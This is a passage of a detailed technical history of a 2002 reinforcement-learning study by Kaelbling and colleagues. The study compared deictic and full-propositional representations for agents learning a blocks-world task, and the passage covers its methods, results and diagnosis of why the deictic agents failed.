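# Leslie Kaelbling's deictic representations and the paper "The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well"

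## Before 2002: learning to act among objects, and naming objects by pointing

A deictic representation describes the world by naming objects by their current relation to whoever uses the description, such as "the cup I am holding" or "the door in front of me". The word comes from the Greek *deiktikos*, "able to show", and linguists use it for expressions whose meaning depends on the speaker and the occasion. In 2001 and 2002, Leslie Pack Kaelbling and three colleagues asked whether a program that learns by trial and error would learn better if it described its surroundings this way. They expected it would, but in a small simulated world of blocks, the deictic program did worse than one with a plain list of every block. They reported this in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* at the 2002 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and the paper went online in 2013.

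Kaelbling, a roboticist and computer scientist, is best known for bringing the partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions under incomplete information, from operations research into artificial intelligence. She moved from Brown University to MIT in 1999. Kaelbling supervised Sarah Finney's master's thesis on the experiments, *Exploring Deictic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2003), and Natalia Gardiol worked at the same MIT laboratory. Tim Oates, of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, had a related interest. In *Robot Baby 2001*, Cohen, Oates and colleagues argued that programs can learn meaningful representations, which skilled engineers nearly always design by hand.

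### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is both a kind of problem and a family of methods for solving it. An agent (here a program) observes its environment and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward, which might be positive when it picks up the right block and slightly negative for every other move. Nobody tells it what the right move would have been. It has to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes its total reward over time. *Learning with Deictic Representation* (Finney, Gardiol and colleagues, 2002), the long MIT memo behind the conference paper, uses π(s, a) for the probability of taking action a in state s, where a state is the environment's situation at one moment.

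Rewards often come late, so the agent must weigh the future against the present. The standard device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ for the one after, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the tenth step counts for 0.9⁹, or about 39% of its face value. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy needs no foresight beyond them. It looks up the actions open to it and takes the one with the highest number.

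The agent starts without these numbers and estimates them from experience. In Q-learning, the classic method, it takes action a in state s, receives reward r, finds itself in state s′, and corrects its old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions b available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. A variant called SARSA replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. Both methods are model-free, meaning the agent learns to predict how much reward will follow but not what the world will do. Both also need exploration, because an agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. So the agent must sometimes act at random, and Finney and colleagues had theirs do so on one step in ten.

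All this assumes that the problem is Markov, meaning that the present observation is enough to predict what follows and knowing the past would not improve the prediction. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, model the external world as Markov, so the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. But under partial observability, the agent doesn't see the whole state, and different states can look the same to it. If two such states call for different actions, the agent has to use the same Q-values for both. Remembering recent steps can sometimes solve this. A problem is k-Markov if the last k steps are enough for prediction, and the agent can then treat those k steps as a single large observation. However, each added step of memory multiplies the number of observations the agent may have to learn about.

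### One rule, many names

Most methods of the time represented the state as a number or a list of attributes, and neither suits a world made of objects. For a table with n blocks, each in one of three colors, the crudest scheme gives every arrangement its own number. The agent might then learn that action 2 is good in state 2397, but as Finney and colleagues point out in the memo, it can't tell from the numbers that state 78512 is nearly the same situation. There are 3ⁿ ways to color the blocks, and the number of ways to stack them grows roughly as the factorial of n.

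A list of true-or-false statements, or propositions, is better: block2-is-red, block12-is-on-block8. Two states that share most of their propositions are visibly similar, and a neural network or a decision tree can exploit the similarity. In this full-propositional representation, however, every block needs an arbitrary name, and the names get in the way. The memo's example is an agent whose job is to pick up green blocks. In first-order logic, which has variables and quantifiers, one line is enough:

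if ∃x color(x, green) ∧ ∀y ¬on(y, x) then pickup(x)

The rule "if some block is green and nothing is on it, pick it up" works for any number of blocks. Without variables, the agent needs a separate clause for each block. The clause for block 1 tests that it is green, that block 2 is not on it, that block 3 is not on it, and so on. With n blocks, that makes n clauses of about n tests each. The agent must also learn each clause separately, since success with block 3 gives it no reason to treat block 7 the same way.

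With n blocks and k colors, there are kn propositions about color and n² about stacking, so ten blocks in three colors need 130 propositions and twenty need 460. The description, like the rule, grows only polynomially. But the number of distinct patterns that the agent could in principle observe is 2 to the power kn + n², which grows exponentially, from about 10³⁹ for ten blocks to 10¹³⁸ for twenty. Many of these patterns are impossible, such as those in which a block is red and green at once. In the conference paper, Finney and colleagues mistakenly write that the number of bits itself grows exponentially; the memo and the thesis have the correct count.

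The full list's one solid merit is that it leaves nothing out, and for a fully observable world Finney could point to proofs that standard methods converge on the best policy. But those proofs apply to an agent that stores each Q-value in a table, and no table can hold 10³⁹ rows. As van Otterlo notes in the 2002 review *Relational Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, there is generally no such proof when a neural network or a tree replaces the table.

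Some researchers had begun to build systems that learn in first-order logic. In 2001, Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Kurt Driessens published one that stores Q-values in a decision tree whose tests contain variables, so a branch refers to "a block" rather than to block 7. According to van Otterlo, it applied what it had learned in the blocks world to harder tasks, but it had to keep every example and build a new tree after each episode. Finney and colleagues were more broadly concerned that logic handles uncertainty badly and that each relational learner needed new data structures and algorithms, while a large body of theory already existed for plain attribute lists. Deictic names seemed to offer much of the generality of logic in a form that existing algorithms could take as input.

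### Pointing without learning

The idea came from work on vision and action in the 1980s. In 1984 the vision scientist Shimon Ullman proposed that people judge spatial relations with "visual routines", sequences of a few elementary operations such as shifting attention and marking a place to return to. Philip Agre and David Chapman, at MIT, used visual routines to connect a program to its surroundings. Their paper *Pengi* (1987) describes a program that engages in complicated, seemingly purposeful activity without an explicit model of the world.

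Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin must kill bees by kicking ice cubes at them before they sting it or kick cubes back. A conventional program would give each bee a name, such as BEE-34 or BEE-35, and record where each one was. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, argues that such names force the program to treat attacks on BEE-34 and BEE-35 as different episodes, although the same moves suit both. Pengi has only the-bee-I-am-attacking. It identifies objects by their position relative to the player and their role in what the player is doing, so it never has to work out which bee it is attacking. This allowed the machinery to be very simple. The part that decides what to do consists of logic gates with no memory, and the little that the program retains is held in its visual markers, which are pointers it can place on an object to inspect it or find it again.

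Pengi did not learn any of this. Agre and Chapman decided which objects deserved a deictic name and wrote the visual routines that find them. Agre remarks that choosing the objects was difficult only because understanding the game was difficult, but that would be a large obstacle for a program that had to choose them itself.

In 1989 Matthew Ginsberg argued that systems which map situations directly to actions must grow exponentially with the number of their sensors. As a test, he proposed the "fruitcake problem", which is to stack lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with Blockhead, a program written in a day. With 152 gates and a handful of markers, it copied stacks in a world of 45 blocks, which allow about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead could do this because it ignored nearly everything in that world. To dig out a block, for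 example, it needed to know where the top of the stack was, but not which blocks lay above the one it wanted. This is a convincing answer to Ginsberg's counting argument, but it shows only that a good deictic policy can exist and be small. As Finney observes, the debate never addressed how an agent might learn one. Chapman himself accepted as fair the criticism that Pengi did not improve with practice.

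### Learning to point

Whitehead and Ballard were the first to combine the two. They saw deictic representation as a way to make the agent's description of the world only as complex as its task. But they immediately ran into a problem they called perceptual aliasing, in which an agent that attends to two or three blocks often receives the same view from quite different situations. This makes learning circular, because the agent must look at the right objects to learn the task but can't know which objects are right until it understands the task.

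Aliasing also distorts the Q-values. A view that sometimes occurs one step from the goal gets a high value, and the agent then relies on that value when the same view occurs far away. Whitehead and Ballard had the agent look around before each physical action and suppressed the values of ambiguous views, so that it came to rely on unambiguous ones. They restricted themselves to deterministic worlds, where an action taken from a view that identifies the situation always has the same result, so an ambiguous view can be detected by its inconsistent results. Their agent learned a simple block-manipulation task. It had one marker for looking and another for acting, and ready-made actions for looking at the top and the bottom of a stack. Finney considers avoiding ambiguous views a severe limitation, since in many tasks the agent must pass through one to reach the goal.

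In 1995 Andrew McCallum let the agent pass through ambiguous views and remember how it got there. Suppose the agent wants the green block and is looking at a red one. If the red block is sitting on the green one, the agent should pick it up. If the red block is on the table, the agent should look elsewhere. The two views are identical, but if the agent remembers that it just looked up from a green block, it can tell that the red one is on top of it. With a short history like this, McCallum solved Whitehead and Ballard's task using a single marker. While exploring, though, the agent followed a teacher's policy instead of its own with some probability. Another researcher, Martin, got an agent to solve harder blocks-world problems by first leading it through easier ones and letting it reuse the solutions as steps.

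Every success in this line of work depended on some form of help. Finney and colleagues wrote in the memo that reinforcement learning did not seem to work in this domain without either perceptual features finely tuned to the task or frequent examples from a teacher. No one had systematically compared a deictic learner with one that had the full list of blocks.

### The programme of 2001 and what the group expected

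Kaelbling, Oates, Gardiol (under the name Hernandez) and Finney set out their programme in a 2001 position paper, *Learning in Worlds with Objects*. Finney presents the thesis as a continuation of that paper, and credits the paper with the green-block rule and the argument that established learning methods need a representation that captures objects and their relations. Van Otterlo cites it for the view that an agent should be able to represent and reason about objects, and for its account of deictic expressions as names whose meaning depends on the speaker.

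The group suspected from the start that truly relational learners would eventually be necessary. Before building them, it wanted to know whether existing techniques broke down among objects, and if so how and why. So, unlike earlier work, it gave the agent no teacher and no markers with meanings fixed in advance. The agent acted through its focus, the only marker it could move freely. It could drop other markers where the focus was, or send the focus back to them. The deictic names would arise from how the agent used the markers. The block under the focus is the-block-I-am-looking-at, and if the agent leaves a marker there and looks away, that block becomes the-block-I-was-looking-at.

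Finney gives an example in which the agent must clear two blocks off a blue one. The agent leaves a marker on the blue block and moves its focus up. Then it places a second marker at the focus and tries to move up again. If the focus and the second marker are now in different places, there was another block above, and the agent repeats the step. If they are still in the same place, the focus is on the top block, and the agent can pick it up. This takes seven actions, while an agent with names and positions for all the blocks needs one. In exchange, the group hoped for better generalization. The routine works for the top block of any stack, so an agent that has learned to remove the red block already knows how to remove the green one beneath it. The agent with names has to learn this separately for every assignment of names to blocks.

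The group also expected deictic representations to scale better. What a deictic agent can observe depends on how many markers it has, and adding blocks to the table doesn't change that number, whereas with the full list, each new block changes the form of the input. A deictic agent could therefore learn in a world with few blocks and use its policy in a world with many. Finney imagined a teacher leading the agent through a series of increasingly complicated worlds, as one might lead a human pupil.

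The remaining hope was that deictic representations would focus the agent's attention. Because the agent sees where it acts, it should tend to see what matters for the reward, and it doesn't have to learn to ignore what it never sees. The group knew that a narrow view can hide relevant distinctions as easily as irrelevant ones, which is why McCallum had called partial observability "a two-edged sword". Finney and colleagues still conjectured that, even if the deictic agent started behind, its learning curve would cross that of the agent with the full list once there were enough irrelevant blocks on the table.

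## The 2002 experiment: setup and results

To see whether the learning curves would cross, Finney and colleagues used one task in two worlds that differed only by an irrelevant block. They borrowed the task from Whitehead and Ballard. The agent has to pick up a green block, first removing anything on top of it. In the first world, blocks1, the green block stands on a table made of three immovable blocks, and a red block sits on the green one. The second world, blocks2, adds a blue block beside the green one.

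Every attempt in the 2002 experiment began from the same arrangement. Whitehead and Ballard had given their agent a random pile of four blocks each time, and its early successes were always on easy piles that needed only one or two correct actions. The 2002 agents had no easy piles because the red block always covered the green one.

### What each agent sees and does

The full-propositional agent identifies every block by an arbitrary name, including the three blocks of the table, and the names change after each success. For each block, it perceives the color, the column and the name of the block underneath. It also perceives whether its hand is full. It can pick up a block by name, put the held block down on the stack under its hand, and move its hand left or right.

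The deictic agents have two markers, the focus and one other. The routine for clearing a stack in Finney's example needs one more marker. In focused deixis, the agent perceives the color of the block under the focus, whether that block is in its hand, and whether the other marker is directly above, below, left or right of it. In wide deixis, it perceives the color of both marked blocks, whether each is in its hand, and whether one marker is next to the other. Neither agent directly perceives whether a block is clear. An agent focused on the green block has to move its focus up to find out whether anything is on top of it, unless the second marker is already on the block above.

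Both deictic agents have the same twelve actions:

- Four move the focus up, down, left or right. If there is no block at the same height on the neighboring stack, the focus drops to the top of that stack.
- Four send the focus to a block of a given color (red, green, blue or table), chosen at random if there are several.
- One picks up the focused block, which works only if the block is clear and not part of the table, and one puts the held block down on the focused stack.
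- One brings the second marker to the focus, and one sends the focus to the second marker.

The number stays at twelve however many blocks there are. The conference paper reports five actions for the full-propositional agent in blocks1 and six in blocks2, which allows one pick-up action for each movable block. This is probably an undercount. The random names also cover the table blocks, and the agent is penalized for trying to pick up the table, so it should need a pick-up action for every name. That makes eight actions in blocks1 and nine in blocks2, and Finney and colleagues use eight later in the memo.

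### How large the problems are

In blocks1, the red and green blocks can stand on the three columns in 12 different ways. In blocks2, the three movable blocks can stand in 60. The memo multiplies these numbers by 4 for two yes-or-no facts, which are whether the hand is full and whether the agent is "awake" (a flag that the learning algorithms need, as explained below). With names, each arrangement also comes in as many versions as there are ways to name the blocks:

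12 × 5! × 4 = 5,760 states in blocks1

60 × 6! × 4 = 172,800 states in blocks2

A deictic agent has no names, but each of its two markers can be on any block:

12 × 5² × 4 = 1,200 states in blocks1

60 × 6² × 4 = 8,640 states in blocks2

These are the underlying, or ground, states. The number of observations that an agent would need to list in a table is a different matter. For n blocks, the memo's factors for the full-propositional agent are four colors, n + 1 possible answers to what lies underneath (any name, or nothing) and three columns, for every block, so the table would need

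4 × (4 × (n + 1) × 3)ⁿ

rows. This comes to about 7.7 billion for blocks1 and 1.4 trillion for blocks2. The memo and the conference paper give "roughly 10 billion" and "roughly 3 trillion", so the second figure is about twice what the formula yields. Nothing in the experiment depends on this, because almost all of these patterns are impossible. The full-propositional agent sees the whole state, so it can meet at most 5,760 different observations in blocks1.

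For focused deixis, the count is 4 × 4 × 2⁴ × 2 = 512. The factors represent, in order, the two yes-or-no facts, the four colors, whether the other marker is in each of four neighboring places, and whether the focused block is in the hand. For wide deixis, the count is 4 × (4 × 2 × 2 × 2)² = 4,096. Each question about a neighboring marker has only two possible answers here, because there are two markers and each can have only the other one or nothing next to it. The memo lists three possible values for each of these questions, which would incorrectly give 20,736.

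| | blocks1 | blocks2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground states, full-propositional | 5,760 | 172,800 |
| Ground states, deictic | 1,200 | 8,640 |
| Observations, full-propositional | about 7.7 billion | about 1.4 trillion |
| Observations, focused deixis | 512 | 512 |
| Observations, wide deixis | 4,096 | 4,096 |

The group's hopes look reasonable on these numbers, because adding the blue block multiplies the full-propositional agent's states by 30 and the deictic agents' by only about 7. However, the deictic agents' number of observations stays the same, so each observation has to cover more states. In focused deixis, each observation stands for at least 2.3 states on average in blocks1 and at least 17 in blocks2.

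The deictic agents therefore received some of their recent history along with the current observation. This undoes much of the reduction in the number of possible inputs. With one earlier observation and the action that followed it, the focused agent has 512 × 12 × 512 possible inputs, or about 3 million. Finney and colleagues concluded that a table of Q-values was infeasible for the deictic agents too, and chose two methods that approximate the table.

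### Learning with neural networks

Their baseline was neuro-dynamic programming (NDP), here meaning Q-learning with neural networks. It was a common method for large problems, and Finney cites its success in backgammon and elevator scheduling. Each action had its own small network. The input was the current observation and the history, with one node for each possible value of each feature. The color of the focused block, for example, took four nodes, exactly one of which was on. The hidden layer was a quarter the size of the input layer, and the single output was the estimated Q-value of that action.

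The group found SARSA more stable than Q-learning under partial observability, as others had before them. They used a version called SARSA(λ), which also gives credit to earlier actions. If o is the agent's observation (with its history), o′ and a′ are the next observation and action, and θ stands for the weights of the networks, each step makes two updates:

e ← γλe + ∇Q(o, a)

θ ← θ + α [ r + γQ(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ] e

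The expression in brackets is the error in the last prediction. The gradient ∇Q(o, a) describes how the prediction depends on each weight, and e is a fading record of recent gradients. When the agent picks up the green block, the error changes the weights used for the last action most, and the change shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step further back. The learning rate α was 0.1 and γ was 0.9. With the memo's λ of 0.7, an action five steps before the last one gets about 10% as much credit as the last one. With the thesis's λ of 0.9, it gets about 35% as much.

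### Learning with a growing tree

A network takes in every input, relevant or not. The group expected to do better with a method that picks out the relevant ones, and Kaelbling had helped invent one, the G algorithm. Chapman and Kaelbling (1991) presented it in *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning* and compared it with neural networks trained by backpropagation. In one domain, G reliably found the optimal policy, while none of a set of network runs did, despite many combinations of parameters. Kaelbling (1996) explains in *Decision Trees*, part of a survey of reinforcement learning, that G could learn very small representations even with an overwhelming number of irrelevant attributes. But it could not find attributes that matter only in combination.

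G begins with a tree that has a single node, so the agent treats all situations alike and stores one Q-value per action. The node has a "fringe" of provisional nodes below it, one for each value of each feature the agent might consider. The algorithm collects rewards for the node and for its fringe. If the rewards in part of the fringe differ significantly from those in the node as a whole, the distinction helps predict reward, so those fringe nodes become permanent leaves with their own Q-values, and each gets a new fringe.

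Finney gives an example of how the tree might grow in blocks1. At first the agent learns only which actions are safe, such as looking at the green block, which never fails. Then it learns that picking something up always fails when the hand is full, so the tree splits on whether the hand is full. After more experience, it learns that picking up a block with an empty hand occasionally earns a large reward, but only when the focus is on green, so the tree splits on the color of the focused block. The tree must later add splits on the previous action and the previous color so that the agent can recognize that a red block is on top of the green one.

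The original G used only the current observation. The group extended it to use features and actions from a fixed window of past steps. Because the agent has no past at the start of each episode, they filled the window with invented steps, which the "awake" flag marks. They also replaced the original statistical test with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and doesn't require the distributions to have a particular shape.

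With these changes, G came close to U-Tree, McCallum's successor to G. In *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum used U-Tree to steer a simulated car through highway traffic, with deictic actions such as shifting into the lane the driver is looking at. The task has over 21,000 states and sometimes requires a memory of three steps, but U-Tree's solution distinguished only 143 situations. It drove better than a policy an expert wrote by hand in two hours.

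This seems to favor U-Tree, which the group tried first. U-Tree stores all its experiences and estimates a model of the world from them, so it needs much less experience than G but more computation. The group's main practical objection was that testing possible splits in the fringe correctly was too slow. To judge a split, U-Tree estimates the value of each stored experience as the reward plus the discounted value of the tree node that the agent reached next. That node's value may itself depend on the split, so a correct test would require recalculating the whole tree each time.

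Finney and colleagues also objected that U-Tree's test mixes real uncertainty about the world with uncertainty caused by a tree that is still crude. This objection seems to apply to their modified G too, because G runs the same test on values that depend on the current tree. The stronger reason for dropping U-Tree was the amount of computation it required.

### How the group measured success

The group trained each agent for 200 steps, then froze its learning and measured the reward it collected over another 100 steps before resuming training. If the agent picked up the green block, the blocks went back to their starting positions, with new random names or marker positions, and it could try again. The curves in the conference paper by Finney and colleagues show averages over ten runs of 2 million training steps in blocks1 and five runs of 5 million in blocks2.

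The settings differ between the three documents. The conference paper refers readers to the memo for details and probably reports the same runs, but the experiments in Finney's thesis, submitted in December 2002, have their own settings.

| | Conference paper | Memo | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for picking up the green block | no figure | +5.0 | +2 |
| Penalty for an action that fails | no figure | −0.2 | −0.2 |
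| Penalty for any other step | no figure | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Random actions during tests | on (10%) | not stated | off |
| Cap on the size of the tree | no figure | 10,000 nodes | 3,000 nodes |
| Best deictic sequence | 9 actions | 6 actions | 6 actions, or 8 for a safer policy |
| Best full-propositional sequence | 4 actions | 4 actions | no figure |

The full-propositional agent needs four actions. It picks up the red block by name, moves its hand, puts the block down and picks up the green one. The deictic agent also has to direct its focus. In the six-action version, it looks at the red block, picks it up, moves its focus to the side, puts the block down, looks at the green block and picks it up. The conference paper's nine-action version starts at the green block and searches upward for the top of the stack, so it would also work if something else were covering the green block.

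Since a longer sequence means fewer rewards in 100 steps, the group scaled each agent's score so that always taking the worst possible action would give 0 and always acting optimally would give 1. Under the memo's rewards, the worst total is −20 and the best for the full-propositional agent is 25 green blocks, or 117.5 after penalties. An agent can therefore score above zero without any success at the task. A full-propositional agent that merely avoids failing actions scores about 0.07, and a deictic agent that does the same scores between 0.11 and 0.15, depending on whether the best sequence has six actions or nine. The assumed length also shifts the deictic curves as a whole, since the same performance scores nearly 40% higher with nine actions than with six.

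The conference paper's tests also included random actions. When one action in ten is random, an agent gets through four steps without a random action 66% of the time, but through nine steps only 39% of the time. This put the deictic agents at some disadvantage even if they had learned the right policy. Finney switched exploration off during testing to see the policies more clearly.

### Results with neural networks

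The full-propositional agent did best in blocks1, which the group had thought possible. The group expected the deictic agents to catch up in blocks2, but they fell further behind. According to the conference paper, they performed worse than before "rather than surpassing, or even approaching" the full-propositional agent.

In the thesis, the ranking was the same in tests without random actions, so random actions can't explain the result. In Finney's first runs in blocks1, the deictic agents had one step of history and the full-propositional agent had none. The deictic agents learned much more slowly but were still improving when the runs ended, so it was still possible that they only needed more time.

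Finney therefore ran the experiment for longer, and found the outcome "even more disturbing". Every deictic run eventually found a good policy and then lost it, while the full-propositional agents appeared to converge on the optimal policy and stay there. The mediocre deictic average in the long runs came from agents that could do the task at some times and not at others, rather than from agents that had half learned it. The networks could evidently represent a good deictic policy and exploration could find one, so the problem was keeping it.

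In blocks2, the deictic agents with one step of history had no real success. Finney then gave them three steps. This seemed likely to make things worse, because neural networks tend to learn badly when only a few of many inputs matter, and most of the inputs in a longer history are irrelevant. The longer history also gives up the compactness that made deictic representations attractive. With three steps, the focused agent has about 10¹⁴ possible inputs, far more than the full-propositional agent has even in blocks2.

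But with the longer history, the deictic agents began to make progress, although some runs still didn't solve the task in the allotted time and the full-propositional agent remained much better. Even longer histories improved performance further, but these runs were so slow that Finney couldn't complete enough of them to report.

One step of history is enough to represent the optimal policy, so the extra steps must help the agent find it. Finney's explanation is that an agent with one step of memory can learn that two actions belong together only if it happens to take them one right after the other. With five steps, it can take the first action, take a few useless actions, take the second, and still have the first in its input when the reward comes. Later exploration can then remove the useless actions.

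When these agents succeeded, however, they used short sequences like the six-action one, choosing each move mostly from what they had just done. An agent that has just looked for the green block at the right point in the sequence picks it up without checking whether it is clear. A single random action, or someone putting the red block back, leaves such an agent lost. Finney describes a safer policy that takes two more actions. Whenever the agent looks at the green block, it moves its focus up. If it then sees red, it removes the red block. If it still sees green, nothing is on top and it can pick up the green block. This policy would score lower in an undisturbed test because the score rewards speed, but Finney considers it better wherever exploration or chance can interfere.

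### Results with the tree

The G algorithm was supposed to use history selectively, and so to help the deictic agents most. According to the conference paper, the deictic agents learned faster with G than any agent did with NDP, but they stopped improving when the tree reached its maximum size and never did as well as the full-propositional agent with NDP. The memo, however, states that learning in blocks2 was slower with G than with NDP. Both documents report that the G agents did not fully master the task in either world with the capped trees.

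According to the thesis, the deictic agents using G found an optimal policy in only a few of ten runs, and they didn't keep it. They spent much of their time on poor policies, sometimes the worst possible ones. The long NDP runs were similar, although NDP and G store Q-values in entirely different ways.

The full-propositional agent learned nothing useful with G. In both worlds, its tree reached the maximum size before the agent had made any progress. For this agent, the neural network learned the task and the tree did not, the reverse of the 1991 comparison. The best result in the experiment came from a standard neural network given a plain list of every block, a combination the group had included only as a baseline.

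## Why the deictic agents failed: the diagnosis of 2002

The extra blue block in blocks2 changed neither the task nor the number of different views a deictic agent could have, so it was unclear why the block hurt the deictic agents. Finney and colleagues first suspected exploration. A deictic agent acts through its focus, and a single random action can move the focus elsewhere. The agent then loses track of the focus because it doesn't directly observe where the focus is, and every added block is one more place it might be.

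### Random actions and a wandering focus

To measure how hard exploration was, the group had agents act at random, without learning, until they picked up the green block. They started from blocks1, added blue blocks on either side of the stack, and averaged the number of steps over 10,000 trials for each agent and arrangement. As the number of blocks grew, the deictic agent's average rose far faster than the full-propositional agent's.

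An appendix to the memo shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the focus is on the red block, the agent's hand is empty and the stack is in the middle column. Only one of the deictic agent's twelve actions, the pick-up, brings it closer to the goal, so it has an 8% chance of advancing. Five actions move the focus off the red block, and a sixth does so unless the second marker is also on that block, so the agent has a 48% chance of going backward. The full-propositional agent can pick up the red block by name from the start. It has a 12.5% chance of doing so, and no action sets it back.

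The group tested two simpler explanations: the deictic agent's longer path to the goal and its larger number of actions. The deictic agent needs at least six actions to reach the goal and the full-propositional agent only four, so the group gave the full-propositional agent a task that takes seven, with two red blocks on the green one. Its random walks became somewhat longer, but nowhere near as long as the deictic agent's. The group then removed the two actions that involve the second marker, which left the deictic agent with ten actions and the full-propositional agent with eight. This made almost no difference. The number of actions was an unlikely cause anyway, since extra blocks don't change it for the deictic agent.

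The group next guessed that the deictic agent did worse because it had to find a block and pick it up in two separate actions. They designed a modified action set for each agent. The full-propositional agent now had to move its hand to a stack before picking anything up, which they expected would make it as slow as the deictic agent. In both sets, the pick-up action took whatever block was on top of the chosen stack. The deictic agent's set also left out the two marker actions.

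To their surprise, the full-propositional agent didn't slow down, and the deictic agent's random walks now lengthened at about the same rate as the full-propositional agent's. The deictic agent's difficulty was therefore having to place the focus on exactly the right block. When the focus starts on a random block in blocks1, the original pick-up works from only one of the five blocks, but the modified one works from any of the three in the middle stack.

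With the modified actions and neural networks, the deictic agents learned about as fast as the full-propositional agent in blocks1 and slightly faster in blocks2. The group had hoped for this advantage, but Finney and colleagues found it unsatisfying. They had obtained it by making the actions depend less on the focus of attention, which had made deictic representations appealing. Such actions also make an agent less flexible, because the designer has fitted them to the task.

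The learning result doesn't separate the effect of hard exploration from the effect of needing a memory, because the modified actions also removed most of the need for history. In a footnote to the conference paper, Finney and colleagues describe a plausible policy that uses only the current observation. The agent looks at the green block and picks up the top of its stack. If its hand is then full, it looks at the table and puts the block down there. This isn't optimal, since the look lands on one of three table blocks at random, and one time in three the agent puts the red block back on the green one. But a stray exploratory action does little harm, because the agent never relies on remembering what it did. Finney and colleagues attribute the improved learning to this policy being available.

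Hard exploration also can't explain why the deictic agents in the long blocks1 runs found good policies and then lost them. The group found more of the explanation in the G algorithm's trees.

### Trees that keep growing

At first the limit on tree size seemed to explain G's poor results, and for the full-propositional agent it probably does. Just to decide which block to pick up with an empty hand, under every possible naming of the blocks, this agent needs a tree with 113 leaves. Finney calculates that those leaves would have 6,667 provisional nodes below them, more than twice the thesis's limit of 3,000 nodes. Since this agent sees everything, the problem comes from the arbitrary names.

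The deictic agents have no object names to distinguish, but their trees also kept growing because the distinctions that help predict reward depend on the agent's current policy. As the policy changes during learning, the tree collects distinctions for every policy the agent has tried.

Finney and colleagues demonstrate this in a maze of seven squares. A corridor runs south from the start. It has a dead end to the east at the first junction, the goal to the east at the second, and another dead end at the bottom. The agent should go south at the first junction and east at the second, but it sees only which neighboring squares are blocked, so the two junctions look the same.

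In one run, G's first two splits produced a policy of going east at both junctions. The agent then went back and forth between the first junction and its dead end until a random action took it south. At this point, G split the dead-end squares according to the agent's previous action. The previous action helped predict reward because, under that policy, an agent that had just moved east into a dead end was probably in the upper one. This was so even though the current view already distinguishes the two dead ends (the exit is west in one and north in the other).

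G cannot remove such a split when the policy improves, and it has to repeat any useful later split in each branch. The added history also allows more complicated policies. The agent might now go east on its first visit to a junction and south on its second, and the tree then needs two values for the same square. The group calls this an "arms race" between the tree and the policy. To test the explanation, they held the policy fixed while the tree grew, and G made few or no unnecessary splits.

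History also makes the tree larger because many histories lead to the same state. An agent that looks up from the green block ends up in the same state as one that looks down, up and up again. G treats these histories as different situations and has to build the same subtree for each.

The maze has no markers, so the arms race comes from growing trees with history rather than from deixis itself. Deixis matters because it forces the agent to use history. According to the memo, earlier work with G probably avoided the problem because the tasks needed no history. McCallum's driving task did need history, but he stopped training at a fairly arbitrary point and noted that the trees would have kept growing.

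Tree size does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Finney let one tree grow for a while, then used its policy to grow a second, smaller tree without the distinctions that mattered only to earlier policies. The agents did no better with the smaller tree.

Finney made a different change that did help, letting G split on an observation and the action that followed it as a pair. G had been testing past observations and past actions separately, but the color of the previous block is informative only if the agent also knows how it moved from that block to the current one. Splitting on pairs multiplies the number of provisional nodes and was practical only because the task needs a single step of history. With this change, every agent found the optimal policy at some point but later lost it.

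### Histories that settle nothing

The history window was meant to make the problem Markov. In the April memo, Finney and colleagues still assumed that an agent in their tasks could always resolve an ambiguity by looking back. By the time of the conference paper, they had found that it couldn't always do so. They found this out while trying to build, by hand, the smallest tree that would let the agent learn the optimal policy.

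Suppose the agent is looking at the table and then uses the action that moves its focus to a red block. It sees red, but it can't tell whether this block still covers the green one or already stands on the table. A longer window would help if it included the step when the agent put the red block down. But the agent may have spent any number of steps since then looking from one table block to another, so no fixed window is always long enough, and the task isn't k-Markov for any k.

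A good policy with a short memory is still possible. Finney's safer policy needs only one remembered step, because the agent creates the history it needs by looking up whenever it reaches the green block. Memory helps much less when the agent acts badly. If the agent in the maze keeps walking west into the wall at both junctions, even a long window contains only copies of the same step.

In the conference paper, Finney and colleagues describe this circle as the fundamental problem with short histories. The agent needs to tell states apart to learn a good policy, but its past observations and actions don't help it do that until it has a good policy. This claim is probably too strong, since random actions sometimes produce an informative history by accident, and the deictic agents did find good policies. The circle makes good policies harder to find, but something else must explain why the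 agents abandoned them.

In later theory, too, the value of a finite window depends on the problem. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) reviews work in which Q-learning with a finite memory converges in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). The resulting policy is near-optimal if the problem has "filter stability", which roughly means that new observations gradually correct errors in the agent's initial beliefs. A deictic agent that only looks along the table gets no observations that would correct a wrong belief about the red block. Researchers are still studying how to learn near-optimal policies of this kind from experience, as in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026).

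### Why a good policy did not last

Finney then built a tree by hand instead of growing one. It had all the distinctions a good policy needs, so the agent only had to learn the Q-values. Every run still reached the optimal policy and then lost it. The most troublesome leaf was for the case where the agent is looking at the green block, its hand is empty, and it has not just checked what is above the block. The block may be covered or clear, and the right action is to look up.

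Finney explains the instability with a simplified model of this situation. Success earns 2, a failed action costs 0.2 and any other step costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Assume that the agent follows the good policy of looking up first. If the green block is clear, picking it up at once is worth 2.0, while looking up first is worth

−0.1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.7

If the green block is covered, the agent looks up and, in this model, clears it with one more action. It then returns to the green block and looks up again, so looking up is worth

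−0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9² × 1.7 = 1.187

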